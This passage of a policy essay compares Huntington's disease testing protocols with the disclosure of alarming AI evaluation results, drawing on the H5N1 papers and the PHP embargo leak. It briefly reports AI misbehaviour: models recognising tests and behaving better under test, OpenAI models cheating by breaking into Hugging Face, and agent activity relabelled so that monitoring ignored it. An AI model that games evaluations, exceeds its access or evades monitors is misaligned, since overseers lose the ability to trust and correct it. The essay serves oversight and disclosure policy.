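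Errors in the repeat count matter mostly near the cut-offs. European guidelines accept an error of one repeat for counts up to 42, so someone with a reported count of 39 could really have 40 and be certain to develop the disease. In a yearly European quality check, 3% to 9% of counts between 2008 and 2010 fell outside the limits then in force. Hensman Moss and colleagues mainly blame fixable problems in how laboratories interpret their measurements, such as not adjusting them to reference samples.

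A harder problem is that the usual test infers the repeat count from the length of a piece of DNA, assuming that a standard sequence follows the repeat. That sequence is different in up to 5% of disease-causing copies in European populations, and in a higher share in African ones. In people with 36 to 39 repeats, one such variant brings on symptoms about 29 years earlier than the count would predict. Findlay Black, Kay and colleagues (2024) warn in *Ascertainment of uninterrupted CAG repeat length and disease-modifying variants* that standard testing misses these variants and so misdiagnoses some people near the cut-offs. They present a modified test that can find them. Hensman Moss and colleagues propose reading the full sequence for anyone with 35 to 42 repeats.

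Clinics know roughly how often the test goes wrong and which patients to worry about. If in doubt, they can send the same person's blood to another laboratory.

### How do evaluations go wrong?

There is no central laboratory for testing dangerous AI. A second team can repeat an evaluation, but there is usually no agreed correct answer to check the two results against, short of waiting to see whether the model causes harm. The model may also have changed between the two evaluations. In their paper on outside access, Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep access to the version they tested after the developer updates the model, because they can't properly replicate a result without it.

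Evaluations can miss a dangerous ability for ordinary reasons. If evaluators test a model with its normal safeguards on, they may see it refuse and learn little about what it could do without those safeguards. A limit on the number of questions may also leave them with too few answers for a reliable result. False alarms are more likely, too, when evaluators don't know enough about how the developer set the model up.

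AI models can often distinguish tests from real use. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts of both and asked them to identify the tests. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92. The same year, Anthropic researchers suppressed patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent the idea of being tested. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests, which suggests that its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising them as tests.

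Testing a gene doesn't change its number of repeats, but a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, so a clean alignment result is less reassuring than it looks. A bad result may be misleading too, because a model could take a contrived scenario for fiction and play the villain. Scores can also reflect cheating, which OpenAI's models were attempting when they broke into Hugging Face.

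### What is one positive result worth?

Even a decent test can produce mostly false alarms if what it looks for is rare. Suppose that 5% of new models have some dangerous ability, and that an evaluation catches 80% of the dangerous models (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of the safe ones (its specificity). These numbers are invented, and for most real evaluations nobody knows the real values.

Take 1,000 models. Of the 50 dangerous ones, 40 test positive. Of the 950 safe ones, 95 also test positive. So there are 135 positive results, and only 40 are right:

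P(dangerous | positive) = (0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 30%

The evaluation has raised the chance of danger from 5% to 30%, which is a big change, but the model is still probably safe.

The child of someone with Huntington's disease has a 50% chance of having the gene before testing. Even if the clinic's test were as inaccurate as this evaluation, a positive result would mean an 89% chance of having the gene. The real test is far more accurate, so the counsellor can treat the result as settled, which an AI developer usually can't do with an evaluation result.

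A second positive result adds strong evidence that a model is dangerous if the two tests are independent, meaning an error in one does not make an error in the other more likely. Of the 40 dangerous models that tested positive, 32 would test positive again, compared with 9.5 of the 95 safe ones. A model that tests positive twice therefore has a 32 in 41.5 chance of being dangerous, or about 77%.

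Independence is hard to achieve, though, because two teams may use the same questions or the same faulty grading. If half of the false alarms come from a flaw that both tests share, 47.5 safe models test positive again, and the chance that a model is dangerous rises only to about 40%. A developer that wants to check an alarming result should use a different kind of test, preferably run by different people, because repeating the same test ten times will mostly show that it gives consistent answers.

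### When is it worth warning people?

A developer doesn't need to be sure that a danger is real before it warns people. It should warn them when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, where p is the chance that the danger is real, B is the benefit of warning now if it is, and C is the harm of warning if it isn't. If p is 30%, the developer should warn when B is more than about 2.3 times C.

| Test results so far | Chance that the danger is real | Warn if B is more than |
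|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 19 times C |
| One positive | 30% | 2.4 times C |
| Two independent positives | 77% | 0.3 times C |
| One positive, then one negative | 9% | 10.7 times C |
| One negative | 1% | 85.5 times C |

If a model might help someone start an epidemic, B could easily be hundreds of times C, and a single positive result is enough. If the worst likely outcome is bad computer code, the developer may want better evidence.

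The rule compares warning now with not warning, but developers will often want to run another test first. That is reasonable only if the second result could change the decision. Suppose the second test is quick and the delay does no harm. If the first test is positive and the second negative, the chance of danger is 9%, and the developer should still warn if B is more than 10.7 times C. In that case there is no point in waiting, because the developer would warn whatever the second test found. If B is between 2.4 and 10.7 times C, it is better to retest first.

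But delay usually does some harm, which makes waiting harder to justify. If half of the benefit would be lost before the second result arrived, the developer should warn immediately when B is more than about 3.6 times C.

The unreliability of evaluations is thus a fair reason for a short delay to check a result, but a poor reason for an open-ended one. How long a delay is justified also depends on who gets the warning. A false alarm that reaches a dozen government specialists might waste a few days of their time, while one that reaches the public could cause panic and make people ignore the next warning. The same 30% could justify calling the specialists today and waiting a week to tell the press.

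### Is there now a reason to know early?

The protocols could let people wait because there was no treatment to miss. Drug trials may be starting to change that, though with many setbacks. In July 2026 Roche told patient groups that its drug tominersen had not delayed the disease in a trial, and it scrapped a study of a second drug because of a safety problem in animals, as Gardner (2026) reports in *Roche scraps two Ionis-partnered Huntington’s drugs*.

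The treatment closest to approval is the gene therapy AMT-130. The FDA, the US drug regulator, is due to decide on it by May 2027. Surgeons use a harmless virus to deliver genetic instructions into the brain, where they reduce production of huntingtin, the protein made from the Huntington's gene. The instructions stay there permanently, so the procedure is irreversible, as the American patient society HDSA notes in its guide *AMT-130* (2025).

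In September 2025 its maker, uniQure, reported that the disease had progressed 75% more slowly over three years in 12 people who had received a high dose. Manufacturing Chemist's *Huntington's breakthrough* (2025) mentioned hopes that more at-risk people would now take the gene test. A year later, the four-year results showed 44% slowing on the same measure, a difference that was not statistically significant. On a separate scale of everyday abilities, such as working and handling money, the slowing was 61%.

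Twelve people is a very small group, and the trial mainly compared them with similar people in the Enroll-HD study who had not had the surgery. Those people might have differed from the patients in ways that affected the results. HDBuzz's *AMT-130 at Four Years* reports that the FDA appeared to change its mind about this design in March 2026, then agreed in June to consider the three-year data. The FDA accepted the application in November, which means only that it agreed to review the evidence. uniQure is preparing a trial of about 200 people, two-thirds of whom will get the treatment, and plans to follow them for three years. HDBuzz reports that screening should begin before the end of 2026, so solid results are unlikely before 2030.

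The case for knowing has become only slightly stronger for a healthy person at risk. The people in the AMT-130 trial already had early-stage disease, and nobody has shown that brain surgery is worthwhile for a carrier who still feels well. Someone who knows her result could watch for symptoms and seek treatment promptly. She may also be able to join a trial, since Hensman Moss and colleagues expect future trials to recruit people with early symptoms or none.

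Treatments given before symptoms would make a much bigger difference. In *Genes offer new clues to stopping Huntington's disease in its tracks*, Dolgin (2026) describes a new generation of therapies meant to act after the first molecular changes but before those changes affect the nervous system. Other companies are still at an early stage with drugs that lower huntingtin. Alnylam's brezosiran lowered it after a single dose, according to HDBuzz's *Turning down huntingtin*, and a trial planned for 2027 will test whether the drug slows the disease.

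If carriers could be treated before symptoms start, the timing of treatment would matter too, especially for irreversible surgery. *Exploring mutation carriers’ preferences regarding onset and progression of disease predictions* describes research projects that aim to predict when symptoms will start and how fast they will progress.

### What can a developer do about a bad result?

Unlike Huntington's doctors, who still hope for a way to act on a bad result, an AI developer can already pause, restrict or fix a model that tests badly. Each week the developer waits, a dangerous model that is still in use, including inside the company, could do harm that the developer might have prevented.

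The developer can also act before it is sure. Pausing an internal model for a few days does much less harm than a mistaken public announcement, so C is small and even a weak result may justify a pause. A good response to a first positive would often be to pause the model immediately and retest it before resuming.

A developer can't always fix the problem an evaluation finds. If it has published the model's weights, other people have copies that it can't recall. Retraining may remove the behaviour only in situations that resemble the test, and this is hard to rule out when the model can recognise a test. In these cases the developer is more like a Huntington's counsellor, who can explain the problem but not remove it.

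Being able to fix a model is not a good reason for its developer to withhold an alarming evaluation result. Pausing the model does nothing about rival models with the same ability, and a government laboratory may need months to prepare a defence.

### Could the details help an attacker?

The details of an AI evaluation may help someone copy a dangerous method, whereas nobody can use a Huntington's result to give someone else the disease.

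The danger depends on how detailed the information is. An attacker who learns that a model can help with a weapon knows which model to try, but one who has a list of the questions that got past its safeguards also knows what to type. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators with deep access may learn how to bypass safeguards and where the filters on harmful requests are weak, and that this knowledge could help an attacker if it leaked. In their paper on internal deployments, Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model could use published details of its safeguards to evade them.

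Biologists had a similar argument in 2011 and 2012, which shows how hard it can be to publish a summary while giving the details only to trusted people.

### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 is a bird flu that rarely infects people but had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. It did not spread easily from person to person, and scientists wanted to know whether it could evolve to do so. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam altered the virus and passed it repeatedly between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do, until it could spread through the air. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin got a similar result with a hybrid of H5N1 and the 2009 pandemic virus. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

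The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both papers. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and the exact mutations. The board had no power to censor the papers, but the journals held them while the argument went on.

There were good arguments for both publishing and withholding the list of mutations. A skilled laboratory might be able to use it to recreate the virus, but public health laboratories wanted it so they could check whether viruses in poultry were acquiring those mutations. The obvious compromise was to print a redacted version and send the full one to people who needed it. The board hoped for this and the US government tried to arrange it, but nobody managed to set up a workable system in time. Someone would have had to decide which scientists in which countries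 qualified, and then stop hundreds of people from passing the details on.

In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting concluded that it would be better to publish both papers in full, after a delay. The board looked at revised versions in late March and changed its position. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper, but only 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June, about six months after the board had asked for cuts. Flu researchers had meanwhile agreed to stop this kind of experiment for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

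Secrecy also made it harder to correct a mistake. None of the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air died, but many people believed that the virus had killed them, and he publicly corrected this only in late February. By then, people had been arguing for two months on the basis of that mistake, and few of them could check it.

An AI developer that plans to give the full details only to trusted people should choose them and agree on terms before it has anything to send. It should protect the method but release the facts that determine how worried people ought to be, such as how often the model succeeded and under what conditions, since these rarely help an attacker much.

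The H5N1 precedent isn't exact, because recreating the virus took a specialised laboratory and considerable skill, whereas anyone with an account might be able to copy a trick for getting past a model's safeguards. This strengthens the case for secrecy at first, but a developer can often repair the weakness, which was impossible with H5N1. Once the repair works and no other model has the same flaw, the details are mostly harmless and the developer should be able to publish them. A developer that cites misuse as its reason for secrecy should therefore be able to say roughly when that reason will no longer apply.

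### Who gains from silence?

A developer that discloses an alarming evaluation result may lose sales, face lawsuits or see its share price fall, whereas a Huntington's counsellor earns the same whatever the result and whether or not the patient hears it. The developer's financial stake matters because decisions about accuracy and misuse involve a lot of judgement, and the developer initially makes them.

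The AMT-130 results show what can be at stake. When uniQure announced its four-year data on 29 September 2026, its shares opened down 41% (Taylor, 2026, *uniQure stock crashes as Huntington’s gene therapy data weaken*). In its own headline, the company described the same data as "Continued Slowing of Disease Progression".

uniQure (2026) did disclose the bad news. The announcement gave the 44% figure near the top, called it non-significant and included the p-value of 0.144. Roughly, this means that a difference at least that large would turn up about 14% of the time if the treatment did nothing. The company also argued that missing data and a bias in the updated comparison group had probably made the effect look too small. Using the previous group instead, it got 54% and a p-value of 0.041, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05.

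uniQure may be right about the comparison group, but readers have reason to be cautious because it ran this analysis after seeing the data, and a lot of money depended on the result. They can still judge for themselves, since uniQure published both figures and labelled the second as post hoc. OpenAI published no comparable numbers for GPT-6.1 Astra.

Developers sometimes have a commercial reason to disclose an alarming result. Evidence that a model is dangerously good at hacking also shows that it is very capable, which some customers and investors will like, but evidence that it deceives its users has no such appeal. We might therefore expect developers to be more forthcoming about alarming capabilities than about alarming behaviour, though confirming this would take a systematic comparison. Developers can also choose which runs to report, and Charnock and colleagues see stable outside access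 as a way to stop them from reporting only the flattering ones.

A private interest can easily change the decision under the warning rule. Suppose B is 5, C is 1, and one positive result has put the chance of danger at 30%. The expected benefit of warning is 1.5 and the expected harm is 0.7, so the developer should warn. Now suppose the warning would also lose the developer 1 in sales, whether or not the danger is real. If the developer counts that loss, the expected harm rises to 1.7 and it will stay silent. This could happen without anyone at the company deciding to hide anything.

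A company that would prefer not to publish an alarming evaluation result could give respectable reasons, such as "we need to run more tests" or "the details could help attackers." Each is sometimes true, but outsiders can't tell from the statement alone whether it is true in a given case. Someone without a stake in the product needs to see the result and judge whether another test could change the decision, or whether the details are dangerous.

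The biosecurity board did part of this job for H5N1, but it faced the opposite pressure. Fouchier and Kawaoka wanted to publish, since scientists build careers on their papers, and the board's role was to ask whether they should hold something back. If a developer already wanted to say less, a board that could only recommend cuts would be of little use, so it would also need to be able to press for disclosure.

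## Which parts of the protocols could a developer use?

A review board that can press for disclosure needs a procedure to hold the developer to, and the Huntington's protocols contain a good part of one. *Guidelines for the molecular genetics predictive test in Huntington's disease* (1994) objects to borrowing only a part, calling the stages "inextricable parts of a whole". That makes sense in a clinic, where nearly every rule protects the same person. In an AI evaluation, a rule that protects whoever ordered the test can leave other people in danger, so a developer has to ask what each rule is for before copying it.

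### The rules one by one

Rule numbers are those of 1994, except for 5.2.5, on ambiguous results, which MacLeod and colleagues added in 2012.

| Huntington's rule | Purpose | Possible AI counterpart | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree the date, manner of delivery and follow-up beforehand (8.2, 8.3, 9.1) | The applicant knows what will happen | A signed agreement on thresholds, recipients and deadlines before the evaluation starts | Keep |
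| Explain errors and ambiguous results before the test (5.2.3, 5.2.5) | Nobody expects a plain yes or no | Say in advance which scores are unclear and what follows from them | Keep |
| Check the family's diagnosis and use an accurate laboratory (6.1, 2.8) | The result is right | Confirm the result with a different test and different testers | Keep and strengthen |
| Use trained counsellors in a mixed team (2.9) | The applicant understands the result | Specialists who can explain a score to the people who must act on it | Keep |
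| Have all support ready when giving the result (8.6) | Nobody faces bad news alone | A plan for restricting the model, with staff ready to carry it out | Keep |
| Make contact within a week, and again if a month passes in silence (9.2, 9.3) | Trouble comes to light early | Progress checks on fixed dates | Keep |
| Write the rules with family organisations | The rules suit the people they affect | Include people who would bear or handle the harm | Keep |
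| Give results in person, never by telephone or mail (8.5) | Time for questions | A secure call, then a written report | Change |
| Keep counsellors from learning the result early (4.1) | Unbiased counselling | Keep graders from knowing which model they are grading | Change |
| Take care when a result reveals something about someone else (2.4) | Protect relatives | Privately tell other developers whose models may have the same ability | Change |
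| Wait a month before deciding on the test (8.1) | Time to think | Think while setting the thresholds, not after crossing one | Change |
| The result belongs to whoever requested it (2.7) | The patient stays in control | The developer and an outside evaluator both hold it | Change |
| Anyone may refuse the test or the result (2, 8.4) | The right not to know | None | Drop |
| Tell no third party without permission (4.2) | Confidentiality | None, though dangerous details stay secret | Drop |

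People can agree on terms more easily before the test, because they don't yet know which terms will suit them. Suppose a developer has promised to act if its model scores "about half" on a biology test, and the model scores 47%. By then the company has a launch date, and everyone can see that a strict reading of the promise could delay it. A month earlier, the same people would have had little reason to argue over whether the threshold was 45% or 50%. Security testers already agree on rules of engagement with the company they are testing before anyone touches a system, as Charnock and colleagues point out.

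Those terms should cover unclear results too. MacLeod and colleagues want laboratory reports to state what the method can miss, such as a very large repeat. An evaluation report could also state that the testers had only four days, or that the model may have recognised the test.

The protocols don't require a clinic to repeat the test before giving the result, but a developer needs a proper second test. The developer should run it after sending the first warning, because otherwise the need for confirmation becomes a reason to delay that warning.

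A developer who discloses an alarming score should also have someone explain it. When a patient lets the clinic send her result to her family doctor, MacLeod and colleagues recommend including a full explanation of what it means. A health official who hears only that a model scored 61% on a biology test can't tell how urgent the problem is. She needs to talk to a biologist who knows which steps the model can help with and which still take years of laboratory practice.

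A developer could keep the one-month wait as time to think before the evaluation. It can take as long as it likes to decide what score would worry it, provided it isn't using the model in the meantime.

The 1994 committee suggested that the consent form should address who owns the result. A developer's contract with its outside evaluator could do the same, giving the evaluator its own copy of the result and the right to share it with named people. Otherwise, the developer alone would decide whether to tell anyone else.

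Developers have no equivalent of the Huntington's family organisations, because most of the people a model could harm don't know they are at risk. The nearest substitutes are those whose job is to protect them, such as public health laboratories, emergency planners and companies that make DNA to order. Civil society groups could speak for the public more generally, although they are unelected. All of these groups should help draft the rules, as Huntington's families did, rather than only comment on a finished text.

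### A deadline for people who do nothing

The Huntington's protocols set no deadline for telling relatives. A woman who tests positive may tell her brother whenever she likes, or never, and her counsellor can only encourage her to do it. Software security has deadlines for disclosure, because a company that hears about a flaw in its product and does nothing leaves its customers exposed.

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a security flaw tells the software's maker privately. The maker confirms the flaw and writes a fix, often sharing it early with companies that distribute the software under an embargo (an agreement to keep quiet until a set date). The fix and a description of the flaw then come out together. Publishing the description first would help attackers at once, while users usually can't protect themselves until they have the fix.

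People who find software flaws set the maker a deadline, typically 90 days, because some makers would otherwise leave a flaw unfixed for years. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, publishes after 90 days whether or not a fix exists. If the maker releases a fix in time, the team generally holds back the technical details for another 30 days so that users can install it. When attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets only seven days.

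### The PHP leak

Two flaws in PHP seriously tested this system in October 2026. By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use this programming language, and under the right conditions either flaw let a stranger run code on a website's server.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces one flaw back to 2024, when a developer working on another problem noticed that PHP could corrupt its own memory if it ran out at the wrong moment. Nobody then knew how to turn this into an attack, and every possible fix would have broken something or created a new weakness. The security team made decisions by consensus but could not agree, so the work stalled and restarted over many months. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".

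On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a way to exploit the problem, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day. PHP released fixes 71 days later, within the usual limit. PHP probably sped up mainly because Calif's report made the danger obvious, so the case is only weak evidence that deadlines work. It is better evidence that a team can leave bad news unresolved for a long time without anyone deciding to hide it.

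Close to 100 companies were preparing for a joint release on 22 October, according to Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*. The secret came out in several ways:

- On 20 October, at about 15:00 UTC, the flaws' reference numbers began circulating online.
- Calif published a video of its attack by mistake. It deleted the video, but copies spread and helped other people to work on attacks, as Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*.
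- A forum user broke the embargo without knowing about the restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*.
- At 07:41 UTC on 21 October, Chainguard, a security company that had received the fix in advance, published it. PHP had already moved the release forward to that day, but it was still more than six hours away.

Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that other security companies had confirmed attacks and that the embargo's guidelines allowed an early release in that case. Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member, replied that people had only been probing and that nobody had reported a successful attack. The Foundation also complained that attackers could now study the fix while most users were still waiting for it.

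Barnes sides with the Foundation, because someone is always probing for flaws and an embargo that ends whenever someone probes is worthless. That seems right as a general rule. But Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that the first attempts to exploit the flaws came on 17 October, three days before the reference numbers leaked. Amazon recorded an attempt that early, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). At least one attacker may therefore have known something about the flaws before the leak.

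Lorenc also said that his company had independently found one of the flaws on the night of 16 October, using an AI model and a basic prompt, after hearing only that something was coming in PHP. If he is right, ninety days may be too long to withhold any finding that a competent outsider with an AI model can rediscover in an evening.

Researchers at Cisco estimated that roughly half of vulnerable PHP systems might never receive the fix. Arghire's *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the October fix was also incomplete, so PHP had to issue another in November. An AI developer that announces a fix should expect somebody to check it a few weeks later.

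### Could it work for AI?

Some researchers have proposed extending coordinated disclosure to AI. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* for standard reports on AI flaws, legal protection for people who report them in good faith, and a way to pass each report to every company whose model may share the flaw. For embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could recommend a period for fixing each problem, then check whether the developer has fixed it.

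This suits some AI flaws well. During its assessment at Anthropic, METR found that changing a single setting could relabel an AI agent's activity so that the company's monitoring ignored it. Anthropic could fix that on its own, and the details would then be fairly harmless.

A dangerous ability is harder to handle. With PHP, outsiders found the exploit and PHP's developers had to fix it, so each side could hold the other to a deadline. When a developer tests its own model, the same company finds the problem and has to fix it, and nobody else knows that a deadline exists. An outside evaluator therefore needs to receive the result at the start.

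The 90-day deadline also has to cover different information than it does for software flaws. Users can at least switch off software once they learn it has an unfixed flaw. Publishing how a model helped with a biological weapon would help an attacker and give the public nothing to switch off. After 90 days, the public should learn that the model has the ability and what the developer has done about it, but not the method.

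### An invented case

Suppose a developer has an unreleased model that several hundred of its staff use. It plans to test the model on 200 questions about laboratory work with dangerous viruses, and specialists will grade the answers. Before the test, the developer signs an agreement with an outside evaluator and a government biosecurity office. A score below 45% is reassuring, 45% to 55% is unclear and leads to a second test within a week, and anything above 55% crosses the threshold.

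On Monday the model scores 61%. With 200 questions the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way, so the true figure could be just below the threshold. The agreement is to act on the score itself, which avoids a debate that day over the true figure.

| Time since the score | Who hears | In what detail | Who may object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | The executive responsible for safety; the outside evaluator | Everything, including questions and answers | Nobody |
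| 24 hours | The chief executive; the board's safety committee; the biosecurity office | The kind of ability, the score, its margin of error and who can use the model | Nobody |
| 7 days | The same people, plus government biologists | The second test's result and the steps the model helps with | The developer may dispute the interpretation in writing |
| 14 days | Safety leads at other developers; DNA-making companies; public health agencies | A warning about the kind of ability and what to look for | The biosecurity office may remove details or recipients |
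| 30 and 60 days | The executive, the board committee, the evaluator and the biosecurity office | Whether the fix works | The evaluator may reject the developer's claim that it does |
| 90 days at the latest | The public | A full account without the method | The developer and the office may request cuts |

The employee who ran the test calls the safety executive and sends the outside evaluator a copy of the results. She doesn't need her manager's permission for either. The executive immediately restricts the model's use to the testing team.

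The company calls the biosecurity office on a secure line on Tuesday morning, with a company biologist on the call to answer questions. The office needs to know that several hundred people were using the model until Monday. A list of the model's answers is unnecessary at this stage and would create another copy that someone could steal.

The outside evaluator then tests the model with its own questions and graders, and gets 58%. If it had got 30%, everyone who had heard the first result would have heard the second within a day. A short account would still have come out at 90 days. Without that account, a developer could avoid embarrassment by calling any bad result a false alarm.

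In the second week, the warning goes to organisations that can act on it. Other developers can test their own models, and companies that make DNA can check suspicious orders more carefully. None of them gets the questions or the wording that worked.

Meanwhile the developer retrains the model and adds a filter. On day 30 the evaluator gets past the filter in an afternoon, so the restriction stays. In the day-60 test, the evaluator tries for two weeks and can't get past it. The developer decides to release the model on day 84, and the report comes out the same day. If the filter had failed again, the report would still have been due by day 90, because the public would have even more reason to know.

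The report gives:

- both scores, the threshold, the margins of error and how many times the testers tried
- in general terms, what the model could help with
- what the developer changed, and how well the change survived testing
- who heard what on which date
- what kinds of detail are missing, who asked for each cut, and when somebody will reconsider it

The evaluator writes the report and states whether any cut affects its conclusions. If the two sides still disagree, the report includes both views. Only the biosecurity office can extend the deadline. It can do so once, by up to 30 days, and must give its reason in the report.

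### Would it slow things down?

A six-stage procedure might be slower than a phone call from a worried employee. Lawyers may want to check every notice, and decisions may have to wait for a committee's next meeting. PHP's developers saw similar delays when their security team needed consensus. The team is now moving to majority decisions, and the PHP Foundation expects stalled problems to reach its leadership much sooner.

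In the invented case, no early step needs anyone's approval, so the safety executive can't stop the evaluator from hearing about the result, and the board can't stop the call to the government. The times are deadlines, so an employee who finds something urgent can make every call in the first hour.

A developer given 90 days will probably use most of them, though. That delay is tolerable while only a few testers have access to the model, but much too long if the public is already using it. In that case, the seven-day limit for software flaws that attackers are already exploiting is a better guide. A week is enough to restrict the model and write a plain warning, and the full report can follow.

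Warnings could also overwhelm whoever receives them. Between July and mid-October, PHP's security team worked through more than 100 reports that turned out to be invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. A biosecurity office with three staff could not handle that many from every developer. A preset threshold should reduce the number of warnings, but the office would still need people who understand evaluations.

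### Would it give secrecy a respectable name?

A developer could sound responsible while saying nothing for 90 days except "We are following our disclosure process." It could give the same answer to employees who wanted to speak out, or to journalists who had heard a rumour.

Project Zero faced a milder form of this problem. In 2025 it began announcing, within a week of reporting a flaw, the affected product and the date the 90-day deadline would expire. Outsiders can now see that a deadline exists without learning how to exploit the flaw.

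A bare notice about biology would be more frightening than one about a web browser, and most people couldn't act on it. The Axios report on unreleased models showed how quickly a warning without results can lead to alarming headlines. It seems better to publish a bare notice only if the public can already use the model or the biosecurity office extends the deadline. Otherwise, the main safeguard is the evaluator's right to publish on day 90 without the developer's permission.

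Developers may resist that right. Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of the findings as long as the public learned the purpose and dates of the assessment. They acknowledge that the clause could persuade more companies to take part but would let those companies suppress bad results. Developers with the worst results would be the most likely to use it, which would make the 90-day deadline almost meaningless.

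The procedure should also preserve employees' legal right to report dangers. A tester who thinks the notices are misleading must still be able to go to a regulator.

### Who gets to know first?

People who receive early notice may use it for their own benefit. A rival could learn what the model can do, and an investor could sell shares before the public heard. A government could be tempted to use a dangerous ability, especially hacking, instead of defending against it.

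Companies inside PHP's embargo had an advantage because they could prepare fixed software before the release. Other people had to rush, and those with old versions got no official fix. Greig cites an analysis that found at least 758,000 internet addresses running versions that PHP no longer supports. Chainguard did make its early fix available to everyone, not only its customers.

A longer list of recipients is fairer but makes a warning harder to keep secret. If, for illustration, each recipient independently had a 1% chance of leaking it, a warning sent to 10 recipients would leak about 10% of the time, and one sent to 100 about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). PHP's troubles came partly from one of the original finders, whom no shorter list would have excluded. Still, a developer should assume that a warning to dozens of organisations will leak, and leave out anything that would be dangerous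 if made public.

Early notice is fairest when it goes only to those who can reduce the harm before the public hears about the result, such as a company that screens DNA orders. A large customer or a friendly journalist would not qualify. Publishing the list of recipients afterwards, with the date each was told, would make favouritism easier to spot.

Foreign governments are harder to warn. An epidemic that began with one developer's model would spread beyond that developer's country, but the company may be reluctant, or legally unable, to warn other states directly. Its own government could pass on the 14-day warning through the World Health Organization. That would give other countries time to prepare but make the list much longer.
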